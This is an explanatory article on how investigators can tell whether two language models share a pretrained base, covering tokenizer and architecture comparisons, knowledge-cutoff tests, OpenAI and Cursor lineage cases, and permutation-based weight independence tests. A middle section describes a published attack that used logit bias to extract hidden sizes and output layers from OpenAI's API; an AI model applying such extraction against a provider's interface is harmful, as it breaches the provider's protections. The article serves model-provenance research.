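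Pythia-160M has 148 blocks of parameters, of which 98 start at the same fixed values in every run. Only the other 50 depend on the seed. At step 0, these differed between the weight-seed models and Pythia-160M by about √2 times their own size, which is what independent random draws should give. If two long lists of weights, a and b, have equal norms and are nearly perpendicular,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b ≈ 2|a|².

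At step 1, however, all 50 blocks matched Pythia-160M's exactly. The training run had apparently reset them.

The team still had to show that the finished models were trained from the reset weights. They used the padding rows of the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. No token uses these rows, so training shrinks them without changing their direction. In all three models, the final padding rows had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with those at step 1.

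The weight-seed models had the same starting weights and text order as Pythia-160M, but they did not end up as copies of it. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients, and in these runs it had kept values computed from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the text in a different order. Hidden traits also passed between the weight-seed models and Pythia-160M much less well than between copies of Pythia-160M.

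Tang and colleagues found a second labelling error by checking which rare tokens were missing from each model's earliest training steps. The data-seed models, which vary text order, were not trained in the orders given by their labels. They still shared Pythia-160M's starting weights and differed from it in text order, so the team could use them for that comparison.

Even a truthful statement that two models had the same recipe and seed doesn't establish that they share a base. One of the retraining runs repeated Pythia-160M with its original seeds, text order and version of the training code, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32. Splitting the work differently changes how each calculation is rounded, and these differences can build up over training. Transfer between this repeat and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different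 text orders.

### The argument over OpenAI's bases

The clearest public statement about the ancestry of a recent OpenAI model concerns GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. In a podcast interview, the OpenAI developer Michelle Pokrass said that the standard-sized GPT-4.1 came from new mid-training and post-training on an older pretrained model, which she did not name. Cloud and colleagues nevertheless cite the interview for the claim that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same initialization and that GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not share it. Some people in online discussions went further and wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the shared base.

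GPT-4o's base is still the most likely candidate for GPT-4.1's base, and the trait transfer between the two models is consistent with that. GPT-4.5 also predates GPT-4.1, but AI Futures Project puts its price per output token at roughly 15 times GPT-4o's, which suggests a much larger network. Two other possibilities are harder to rule out. OpenAI may have had another pretrained model of about GPT-4o's size that it never released under its own name. It may also have moved later versions of GPT-4o onto a newer base without announcing it, in which case GPT-4.1 might share a base with those versions but not with the GPT-4o of May 2024.

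Outsiders disagreed more about GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. Before its release, AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to post-train GPT-4.5 or a new base of similar size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI instead heavily post-trained a smaller model. In its rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind of post-training could match GPT-4.5, which might have needed $200 million of pretraining. Commercial pressure also left OpenAI little time to work out how to post-train a larger model. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, a post on the Alignment Forum, judges that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model.

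Neither judgement identifies the base. A fresh pretraining run of about GPT-4o's size and quality would fit both, as would GPT-4o's own checkpoint.

In November 2025, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis made a stronger claim in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. If so, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably came from GPT-4o's base. But the claim does not cover every pretraining run. GPT-4.5 came after GPT-4o and needed a great deal of pretraining, so it fits the claim only because OpenAI never deployed it broadly. A smaller run that did not count as full-scale would also fit the claim, and could have produced a new base for GPT-5.

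There is, however, an economic argument for replacing bases often. Suppose that serving GPT-5 costs OpenAI $250 million a month and that a new base could do the same work 40% more cheaply. The new base would save $100 million a month, and training it might cost tens or hundreds of millions, so frequent replacement could pay for itself. This calculation omits staff time and the risk that a new base will undo careful post-training work. Much of the fall in the cost of a given capability also comes from better post-training, which can make an old base worth keeping. The potential savings are a reason not to assume that a base lasts for years, but they can't show whether a developer has replaced the base of a particular model.

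The hints about GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, suggest a different base. A Microsoft blog post described the series as having a new architecture. Taken literally, that would rule out a complete copy of GPT-4o's weights, although some could have been carried over, as Solar Open 2 shows. Press reports are harder to use because they rely on code names. In early December, The Information reported on a model called Garlic, which refined an earlier pretraining effort called Shallotpeat. OpenAI staff joked about garlic around the time of GPT-5.2's release, but some outsiders argued that Garlic was too unfinished to be released nine days after the article, and identified it as GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 instead.

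### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. AI Futures Project used cutoffs as one of two main clues to how OpenAI's models are related. The group doubted that post-training could move the cutoff, so it inferred that a reasoning model very probably did not come from a base with a different one.

But mid-training can change a model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023 and GPT-4.1 one of June 2024, so AI Futures Project listed them as having separate bases. If the older model in Pokrass's account was GPT-4o's base, that conclusion was wrong, at least under the definition of a shared base that matters for trait transmission. A matching cutoff is not strong evidence for a shared base either, since a company can pretrain two models of different sizes on the same text.

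A finer test is to turn off web search, ask the model about many dated events, such as the deaths of well-known people, and plot the share of correct answers by month. Accuracy normally falls toward the end of the pretraining data, because people had written little about the latest events when the data was collected. If the developer adds newer text in mid-training, accuracy can recover for later events, leaving a dip where the pretraining data ended.

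Someone outside OpenAI who ran such a test on its models found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did worse on events from late 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. GPT-5.2 had no such dip, though it did unexpectedly badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 being built on updated versions of GPT-4o's base, and GPT-5.2 on a different base.

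The curves are more direct evidence of the training data's dates than of the weights' origin. If OpenAI had added newer pages to GPT-4o's old collection of text and pretrained a new model on both, the dip could look much the same. The person who made the plot allowed for this, writing that OpenAI had added data to either the old dataset or the old base. Heavy mid-training could also fill in the dip and hide the fact that two models share a base.

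A model can also answer wrongly when it has the information. If it assumes it is still mid-2024, it may deny that someone died in 2025 even if its training data included the news. GPT-5.2's weak results for that period could therefore come from its post-training. The lack of a dip in its results for late 2023 is harder to explain by post-training, so it is better evidence of a different base.

### Price and speed

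AI Futures Project also used price as a clue, since larger networks cost more to run. Mid-training and post-training usually don't change a network's size, so two models that share a base should cost their developer about the same per token. Outsiders guessed from GPT-5's cost and speed that it was about the size of GPT-4.1. They needed figures from OpenAI's API because ChatGPT routed questions between different modes of GPT-5.

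A large price gap between two models suggests that they differ in size, which would normally rule out a shared base. Similar prices are weaker evidence, because separately trained models can be the same size. But even a large gap is only a rough measure of size. GPT-4.5's price was about 15 times GPT-4o's, but AI Futures Project estimated that it was only around five times as large, partly because larger models are disproportionately difficult to serve and partly because OpenAI might have wanted to discourage use.

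The same network can also become cheaper when its developer moves it to newer servers. If the developer uses mid-training to adapt the model to a more efficient way of storing long conversations, the descendant may run faster than its base, and an outsider could mistake it for a smaller model.

### OpenAI's perplexity chart

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its base models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a common measure of pretraining progress that developers could use in safety standards. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki could have shown which releases share a checkpoint, but the chart only identifies base models by the releases they became, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model.

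The scores might still help. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. One checkpoint has one score on a fixed text, apart from rounding, so exactly equal scores for two releases would be good evidence of a shared base.

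Scores that are merely close are much less informative. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's scores fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. A base from one year later therefore typically gave the correct token a probability only about 2% higher (e^0.022 ≈ 1.022), so two separate pretraining runs could easily have similar scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, as do GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

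A difference in scores can also mislead. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so extra code in mid-training could improve an old base's score if OpenAI measured it after that stage. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase says the scores may not correct for this. The scores are averages per token, so dividing the same text into fewer, longer tokens changes them even if the model predicts the text equally well. The improvement that began with GPT-5.3 is therefore a reason to look for a new base there, but the chart cannot show whether the cause was new pretraining or a thorough refresh of GPT-5.2's base.

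### What disclosure rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form for developers who sign the code. A developer who made a model by modifying or fine-tuning another general-purpose model already on the market must name the earlier model. Regulators ask for this information, but the public may never see it.

A company can train two products from an internal checkpoint that it never released. Neither product is then a modification of a model "on the market", so both forms could be complete without revealing the shared base. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, and companies that build on a model are entitled to part of it. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to.

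Developers have been voluntarily disclosing less. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index covers many subjects besides which base a model was built on, so a low score does not prove that a company conceals its bases.

A customer with enough influence can ask the developer directly. The customer should avoid the term "base model" and ask whether the two products inherited any weights, at any stage, from the same checkpoint. If the answer is yes, the developer should also name the checkpoint and state what proportion of its weights each product inherited.

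## Comparing tokenizers and architecture settings

If the documents leave the question open, an investigator can compare the two models' tokenizers and architectures. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers choose the tokenizer and architecture before pretraining, and later training usually changes neither, so two models with a shared base tend to match on both. The comparison is quick, and part of it can be done even on closed models. But many independent models also match, because developers copy each other's designs and reuse their own.

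### How a tokenizer splits text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. The developer repeats this step, building longer tokens, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, often more than 100,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "owl" six times, "owls" three times, "bowl" four times and "low" five times. The pair o + w occurs 18 times, so it becomes the first merge. The next merges are ow + l (13 times), l + ow (5), b + owl (4) and owl + s (3). To split new text, the program applies the merges in the order it learned them. In "lowlands" it joins o and w, then joins ow and l, which gives

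l · owl · a · n · d · s.

A tokenizer that had learned "low" before "owl" would have the same vocabulary but would split the word as

low · l · a · n · d · s.

During pretraining, a model learns a row of weights for each token in its embedding table, and usually another in its output layer. If a developer changes the tokenizer, the row learned for "owl" might be used for "tax". The developer would have to supply suitable rows for all the new tokens and probably train the model further. *Achieving Tokenizer Flexibility in Language Models through Heuristic Adaptation and Supertoken Learning* (2025) calls this problem tokenizer lock-in. A company that is only fine-tuning a model rarely has a reason to do this work, so most descendants keep their base's tokenizer.

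### Comparing two public tokenizers

The simplest way to compare two tokenizers is to measure the share of tokens that appear in both vocabularies. A high share by itself is weak evidence of a shared base. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 share about 110,000 tokens, or 86% of Llama 3's vocabulary. Alibaba and Meta pretrained these models separately, but both companies had extended a vocabulary that OpenAI published. Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo share about 71,000 tokens, or 54% of Mistral NeMo's vocabulary.

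Merge order is stronger evidence than shared vocabulary, because two developers who build tokenizers separately will find many of the same common words but are very unlikely to learn 100,000 merges in the same sequence. If the two merge lists are identical, one tokenizer is almost certainly a copy of the other. If one list is the beginning of the other, somebody probably extended the shorter one.

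Special tokens are reserved markers for things like the start of a user's turn or a call to an outside tool. Developers often add or rename them during post-training. *Qtok* (2024), a comparison of multilingual tokenizers, found that models in one family usually have identical tokenizers apart from these tokens. Differences in special tokens are therefore little reason to doubt a shared base, but an unusual one that appears in both models is a useful lead.

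A model's behaviour can also reveal some of its tokens. A string may be common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the pretraining text, perhaps because the developer filtered out the pages containing it. Training then barely updates that token's embedding row, and the model may fail at something as simple as repeating the string. Researchers call these glitch tokens. Byte-pair encoding produces them even without this mismatch, because it creates some fragments only as steps toward longer tokens, and those fragments almost never occur alone.

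*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) finds likely glitch tokens from a model's weights, then shows how to use them on closed models. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, and its "large" model failed on strings that cause problems for Mistral's open models. The large model also sometimes produced special tokens that Mistral later confirmed were in the tokenizer of its open 8x22B model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer is public, candidate glitch tokens included "useRalative", presumably a misspelled name from code.

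These failures mainly identify the tokenizer. If two companies adopt the same tokenizer and pretrain on similar, filtered text, their models will mishandle many of the same strings even if they share no weights. A descendant can also lose its ancestor's glitches if later training includes the missing strings. *GlitchPatch*, from October 2026, proposes a repair that changes how the affected text is split without changing the weights.

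### Token counts from a closed model

Developers of closed models don't always publish their tokenizers. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of what different languages cost to process, left Claude and Gemini out of its main comparison for this reason. Their interfaces return the number of tokens in a text, but not the vocabulary or where the text splits.

Token counts are often enough to compare tokenizers, because an investigator can choose strings that tokenizers split differently. The count for a request usually includes a hidden system prompt, so the investigator has to subtract the count for a baseline request. If a baseline of "Hello" and a line break uses 2,014 tokens, and adding a string after the break brings the total to 2,023, the string accounts for nine tokens. The baseline includes the line break so that the break doesn't add to the difference.

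*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a developer's blog post, applied this method to an anonymous model that appeared in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The author sent 17 strings and compared the counts with those of four public tokenizers. These are five of them:

| String | Pony Alpha | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
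| 123456789012345 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Привет мир | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 中文测试文本示例 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| indivisibility | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The long number separates the candidates well. Qwen2.5 gives every digit its own token, for a count of 15, and Llama 3 groups digits in threes, for a count of 5. Only the tokenizer of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched Pony Alpha's count of 9. "Indivisibility" doesn't help separate them because all four tokenizers split it into the same number of tokens.

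GLM-4's tokenizer matched Pony Alpha's token counts on 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and the other two on 10 each. Six strings had the same count with all four tokenizers, so they couldn't help tell them apart. On the remaining 11, GLM-4 matched 10, Qwen2.5 matched 5, and the other two matched 4 each. Zhipu AI confirmed that Pony Alpha was part of the GLM-5 system five days after the model appeared.

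The author took the one mismatch, on the emoji, as a sign of a small tokenizer update and therefore of a newer model. The guess was right, but the reasoning was risky because both the match and the mismatch were taken as support for it. The author is more careful about the method's limits, noting that it identifies a family of tokenizers and could not have separated GLM-5 from a hypothetical GLM-4.8. The same limit applies to Ox Alpha, a later anonymous model. AlternativeTo's *GLM-5.3-Flash, tested as Ox Alpha, released with hybrid architecture & scaling efficiency* (2026) describes it as the first model in the GLM-5 series that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, built to handle more than text from the start. It may well have had its own pretraining run, and a match with the GLM tokenizer could not have ruled that out.

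An investigator can also compare two closed models without knowing either vocabulary, by sending both the same few hundred strings and comparing the token counts. One clear difference shows that the tokenizers differ. Identical counts are less decisive, because tokenizers can split a string differently but produce the same number of tokens, as in the two six-token versions of "lowlands" above. Special tokens make good test strings because a tokenizer that recognises one counts it as a single token, but some interfaces deliberately treat them as ordinary text.

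### Architecture settings

Open models come with a configuration file that lists their main dimensions. The table gives the settings most worth comparing.

| Setting | What it measures | Can a descendant differ? | Can an interface reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer count | How many processing blocks the network applies in turn | Yes, if the developer removes, repeats or adds layers | No, though speed gives a rough hint of overall size |
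| Hidden size | How many numbers represent each token between layers | Rarely, since a change affects almost every weight matrix | Sometimes, from output probabilities |
| Attention heads | How many units in a layer relate tokens to one another in parallel | Rarely | No |
| Expert count | How many alternative sub-networks a layer can choose from | Yes, if the developer removes or copies experts | No |
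| Position encoding | How the network represents the order of tokens | Often, after training for longer texts | Only indirectly, from the maximum text length |

A difference in hidden size or number of attention heads is good evidence against ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint. A difference in position encoding is much weaker evidence, because developers often adjust it when adapting an existing model to longer documents.

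Two models can agree on all five settings without sharing a base. According to their public configuration files, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, but Mistral and Meta pretrained them separately. Separately trained models can match because these sizes suit the hardware and because copying a design that works saves a developer many experiments.

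### Recovering the hidden size from probabilities

Of these settings, an outsider can measure only the hidden size with any precision, and only if the interface gives enough information about token probabilities. The method relies on the network's last step, which multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh.

The result z is a list of raw scores, which the model then converts to probabilities. It may contain 150,000 scores, but they all depend on the same d numbers, where d is the hidden size. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden size of two, and h is (a, b). Its scores might be

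(a, b, a + b, 2a − b).

For every prompt, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the first two also determine the fourth. A large collection of these lists would therefore vary in only two independent directions. To count the directions for a real model, an investigator collects more lists than the suspected hidden size and applies singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every score in a list, which can add at most one direction.

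Two groups published attacks of this kind in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older models ada and babbage, and extracted their output layers for less than $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues estimated a hidden size of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

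OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers could push a chosen token and a reference token into the reported list by adding the same large bias to both. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the bias and leaves the original difference in scores. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them every token's score relative to the reference token.

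OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the Carlini group told them about the attack, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining bias and reported probabilities in this way. The calculation needs scores for the same large set of tokens across many prompts, so a short list of top tokens is not enough. Support for probabilities and bias varies between companies and between one company's models, so an investigator has to check each product's current documentation. For most closed models, the tokenizer will be easier to test than any architecture setting.

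### The Composer 2 case

In March 2026 a tokenizer comparison helped expose the base of a commercial model. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, launched Composer 2 on March 19 without naming the model it was built on. The next day a developer known as Fynn inspected traffic to and from Cursor's programming interface and found this model identifier:

accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

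Anysphere makes Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" points to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon did so again.

Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer and reported that it was identical to Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post reconstructing the events, quotes his conclusion that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". Du also asked publicly why Cursor was not respecting Kimi's licence, apparently unaware that the companies had a commercial arrangement. Moonshot's official account soon congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Composer 2 was built on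 Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor had authorised access through the hosting company Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Cursor's vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, also confirmed the base. Co-founder Aman Sanger said the company should have mentioned it from the start. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 and described how the company chose it over two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

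Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base, according to VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim, and Cursor's technical report does not give a share. If the compute figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on training as Moonshot had.

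Cursor built Composer 2 from the complete Kimi K2.5 model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it further on code before applying reinforcement learning. The one-quarter figure is therefore not the share of Kimi's weights that Composer 2 inherited, and it doesn't measure how far the weights moved. Cursor says the changes at each reinforcement-learning step were small enough to compress to a few gigabytes, even though training could adjust every weight. The two models share a base in the sense that matters for hidden trait transmission, though the extra training could still have weakened the effect.

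The identifier was the most direct clue, since it named the model. The tokenizer match guarded against a misleading label and helped narrow the candidates. If Cursor had built on GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2 and kept the tokenizer, Du's comparison would have shown a mismatch. But the match could not distinguish a descendant of Kimi K2.5 from a new model that Cursor had pretrained with Kimi's public tokenizer. That alternative was unlikely, mainly because Cursor would have had to pay for a very large pretraining run and then not advertise it.

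The same match may mean less for Cursor's later models. Composer 2.5 also came from Kimi K2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is now training new models from scratch. If Cursor keeps the tokenizer for convenience, a future Composer model could share Kimi's tokenizer without inheriting any of its weights.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Developers have good reasons to reuse a tokenizer in a new pretraining run, since their training data, software and customers' cost estimates may all depend on it. OpenAI's public tokenizer library assigns the same tokenizer, o200k_base, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o, so it almost certainly had its own pretraining run. Microsoft AI also used o200k_base for a model it says it pretrained from scratch. The shared tokenizer therefore doesn't help determine whether GPT-5 was built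 on GPT-4o's base.

The independent Pythia-160M models that Tang and colleagues studied are a cleaner example because their lineage is known. They all have the same tokenizer and architecture, so comparing those features would not distinguish them from copies of one base.

Large open models also reuse architectures. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers and 384 experts, according to Digital Applied (2026). DeepSeek-V3 also has 61 layers, but 256 experts, and Cursor's engineers call the dimensions of Kimi's attention heads the "DeepSeek shapes". Moonshot, Kimi's developer, nevertheless pretrained its own weights.

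A match is stronger evidence of a shared base when fewer unrelated models would also match. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a match if two models share a base by the probability of a match if they do not. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of descendants keep their base's tokenizer and that a company reuses its tokenizer in 70% of its new pretraining runs. For two models from that company, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which is weak evidence. If the models come from different companies and only 2% of unrelated models use that tokenizer, the ratio is 0.95/0.02, or about 48. Du's finding was closer to the second case, since few companies outside Moonshot had any reason to use Kimi's tokenizer.

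With the same made-up figures, a mismatch between two models from one company has a probability of 0.05 if they share a base and 0.30 if they do not, a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 against a shared base. For example, OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a good reason to think that GPT-4o had a new base.

### Descendants with a different tokenizer

A mismatch is not conclusive, because a developer can transplant a tokenizer from one model, the donor, into another. Goddard and Fernandes Neto do this without any further training. The recipient keeps its own embedding rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain. For a token that is new to the recipient, the method finds a small set of shared tokens whose rows in the donor, multiplied by suitable weights αⱼ, add up to roughly the new token's row:

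e(donor) ≈ Σ αⱼ eⱼ(donor).

It then combines the recipient's rows for those same tokens, using the same weights:

e(new) = Σ αⱼ eⱼ(recipient).

If the donor's row for "owls" is about 0.8 times its row for "owl" plus 0.3 times its row for "birds", the method gives the recipient a row for "owls" by combining its own "owl" and "birds" rows with the same multipliers. This relies on earlier findings that separately trained embedding tables are often close to rotated copies of one another.

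Transplanting a tokenizer can visibly damage a model's performance. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo the Llama 3 tokenizer, its score fell only from 64.5% to 62.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but from 55.9% to 14.6% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. They attribute the mathematics drop to how the tokenizers split numbers, since Mistral NeMo had learned to process single digits and Llama 3 groups them in threes. A transplant between two models that both use single digits lowered the mathematics score by only about 6% in relative terms.

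Further training can repair much of this. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 base models with a 49,000-token one better suited to Portuguese. They then trained the models on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese text, less than 0.3% of the amount Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen3. The largest model then scored higher on average on Portuguese tests than the Qwen3 model it came from.

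A developer can make a smaller change by keeping the vocabulary but altering the merges, so that the same word splits in a different place. The model may then need less repair, because language models can understand text split in ways they never encountered in training, as *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* notes. Finding the same tokens with different merges is therefore weaker evidence against a shared base than finding an unrelated vocabulary.

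Transplants can also make independent models' tokenizers match. Distillation from token probabilities is simplest when teacher and student use the same vocabulary, so a developer might give the student its teacher's tokenizer. Goddard and Fernandes Neto list distillation among the uses of their method. The resulting match would be a sign of distillation, and would not show whether the two models already shared a base.

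Comparing only tokenizers may lead to both kinds of error with the Tucano project's models. Corrêa and colleagues adapted Qwen3 by replacing only its vocabulary and the associated embeddings. They also pretrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch, apparently with the same Portuguese tokenizer. A tokenizer comparison would group this model with the adapted Qwen3 models, although they are unrelated, and would separate the adapted models from Qwen3. Comparing weights could still reveal the adapted models' origin, because they began their Portuguese training with Qwen3's inner layers intact.

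## Testing two sets of weights for independence

An investigator who can download both models can compare their weights, even if the developer of one has replaced its tokenizer. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test with an exact p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models were independent. The test relies on the order of a network's units. Chance sets this order before training begins, and it doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so two models are unlikely to have the same order unless they inherited it.

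### The null hypothesis

The test starts by assuming that the two models began from separate random initializations. This assumption is the null hypothesis, which the evidence may lead the investigator to reject. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. They count the training data, its order and every other choice as part of a fixed procedure that turns starting weights into final ones.

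Two models with separate starting weights are therefore independent even if they learned from the same text, or if one learned from the other's outputs. This suits an investigator worried about hidden traits, because it separates a student that only imitated a teacher from one that also inherited the teacher's weights. Rejecting the null hypothesis means the weights have a common source. One model may be a fine-tuned version of the other, both may descend from a third, or one may contain parts of the other.

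### Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

A language model's layers are a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In models built like Meta's Llama, the feed-forward part contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit i has three lists of weights: gᵢ (the gate), uᵢ (the up weights) and dᵢ (the down weights). If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, the output is

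f(x) = Σ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) dᵢ,

where σ is a fixed function and the sum runs over all the units. A sum comes out the same in any order. If someone swaps units 3 and 7, moving all three lists for each, the numbers change places in the file but the model's outputs stay the same. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes the same symmetry for simple networks of any depth, in which the units of each hidden layer can change places separately.

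Ordinary training does not depend on the order either. At the start, the program draws every unit's weights from the same distribution, so all orders are equally likely. Some weights may start at a fixed value such as zero, which does no harm if every unit gets the same value. Gradient descent then changes each unit by an amount that depends on the data and the current weights, but not on the unit's number. The optimizer's running averages make no difference, because each belongs to a particular weight and would move with it. Shuffling the units and then training therefore gives the same model as training first and shuffling afterward:

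A(π(θ₀)) = π(A(θ₀)),

where θ₀ is the starting weights, A is the training procedure and π is the shuffle.

A procedure that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would break this rule, but developers have no reason to use one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, breaks the equation for any particular sequence of switched-off units. But it treats all units alike on average, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this is enough for the test to remain valid. Developers of language models now rarely use dropout.

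### An exact p-value from shuffled copies

A block with h hidden units has h! possible orders, where h! is h × (h − 1) × … × 1. Training from new random weights produces one of these orders by chance, while fine-tuning an existing model keeps its order. If two models have their hidden units in the same order, they almost certainly didn't start from separate random weights.

To test models A and B, the investigator first measures how similar their weights are, for example by the distance between them. The investigator then makes T copies of A, shuffles the hidden units of each copy at random, and measures how similar each copy is to B. If k of the copies are at least as similar to B as the real A is, the p-value is

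p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, the real A is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all T + 1 versions. With 99 shuffled copies, it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If B descends from A, the real A should come first almost every time, because shuffling destroys the correspondence between the two models' units. Zhu and colleagues call this procedure PERMTEST and break ties at random. It needs no retraining, because a shuffled copy of the finished model can stand in for a model trained from shuffled starting weights.

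The p-value is valid for any measure of similarity, although a poor measure will make the test miss related pairs. It also requires no assumptions about how B was trained. An investigator who knows how A was trained can therefore control the rate of false alarms without trusting B's developer, though B's developer may still be able to hide a real relationship.

Shuffling also makes distance a more useful measure. Earlier researchers had rejected distance as a sign of relatedness because some related models were farther apart than unrelated ones. For two lists of weights a and b, the squared distance is

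|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b.

A model with larger weights can be far from every other model, including those that share its base. But shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the weight vectors, |a| and |b|, so the real A is closer to B than its shuffled copies are only if its weights align better with B's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the shuffles in effect put the distances on a standard scale.

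### Matching the units

Shuffling takes a lot of computing to reach a low p-value. With 99 shuffled copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by testing the order of the units directly.

One test uses the up weights from one block of each model to calculate the cosine similarity between every unit in model A and every unit in model B. A standard algorithm then pairs the units one to one to maximize their total similarity. If the models are related, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are independent, every possible pairing is equally likely, because A's units could just as well have come in any other order.

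These are three possible results for a toy block with eight units:

| Unit in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in B, perfect order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Partner in B, one swap | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Partner in B, scrambled | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Eight units have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so two independent models have a 1 in 40,320 chance of a perfect match. To score imperfect matches, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation,

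r = 1 − 6 Σd² / [h(h² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's. The perfect order scores 1. The row with one swap has Σd² = 2 and scores 0.976. Seven orders have exactly one swap between neighbours, so the chance of doing at least this well is 8 in 40,320, or 1 in 5,040. The scrambled row has Σd² = 80 and scores 0.048, which is no evidence of a relationship.

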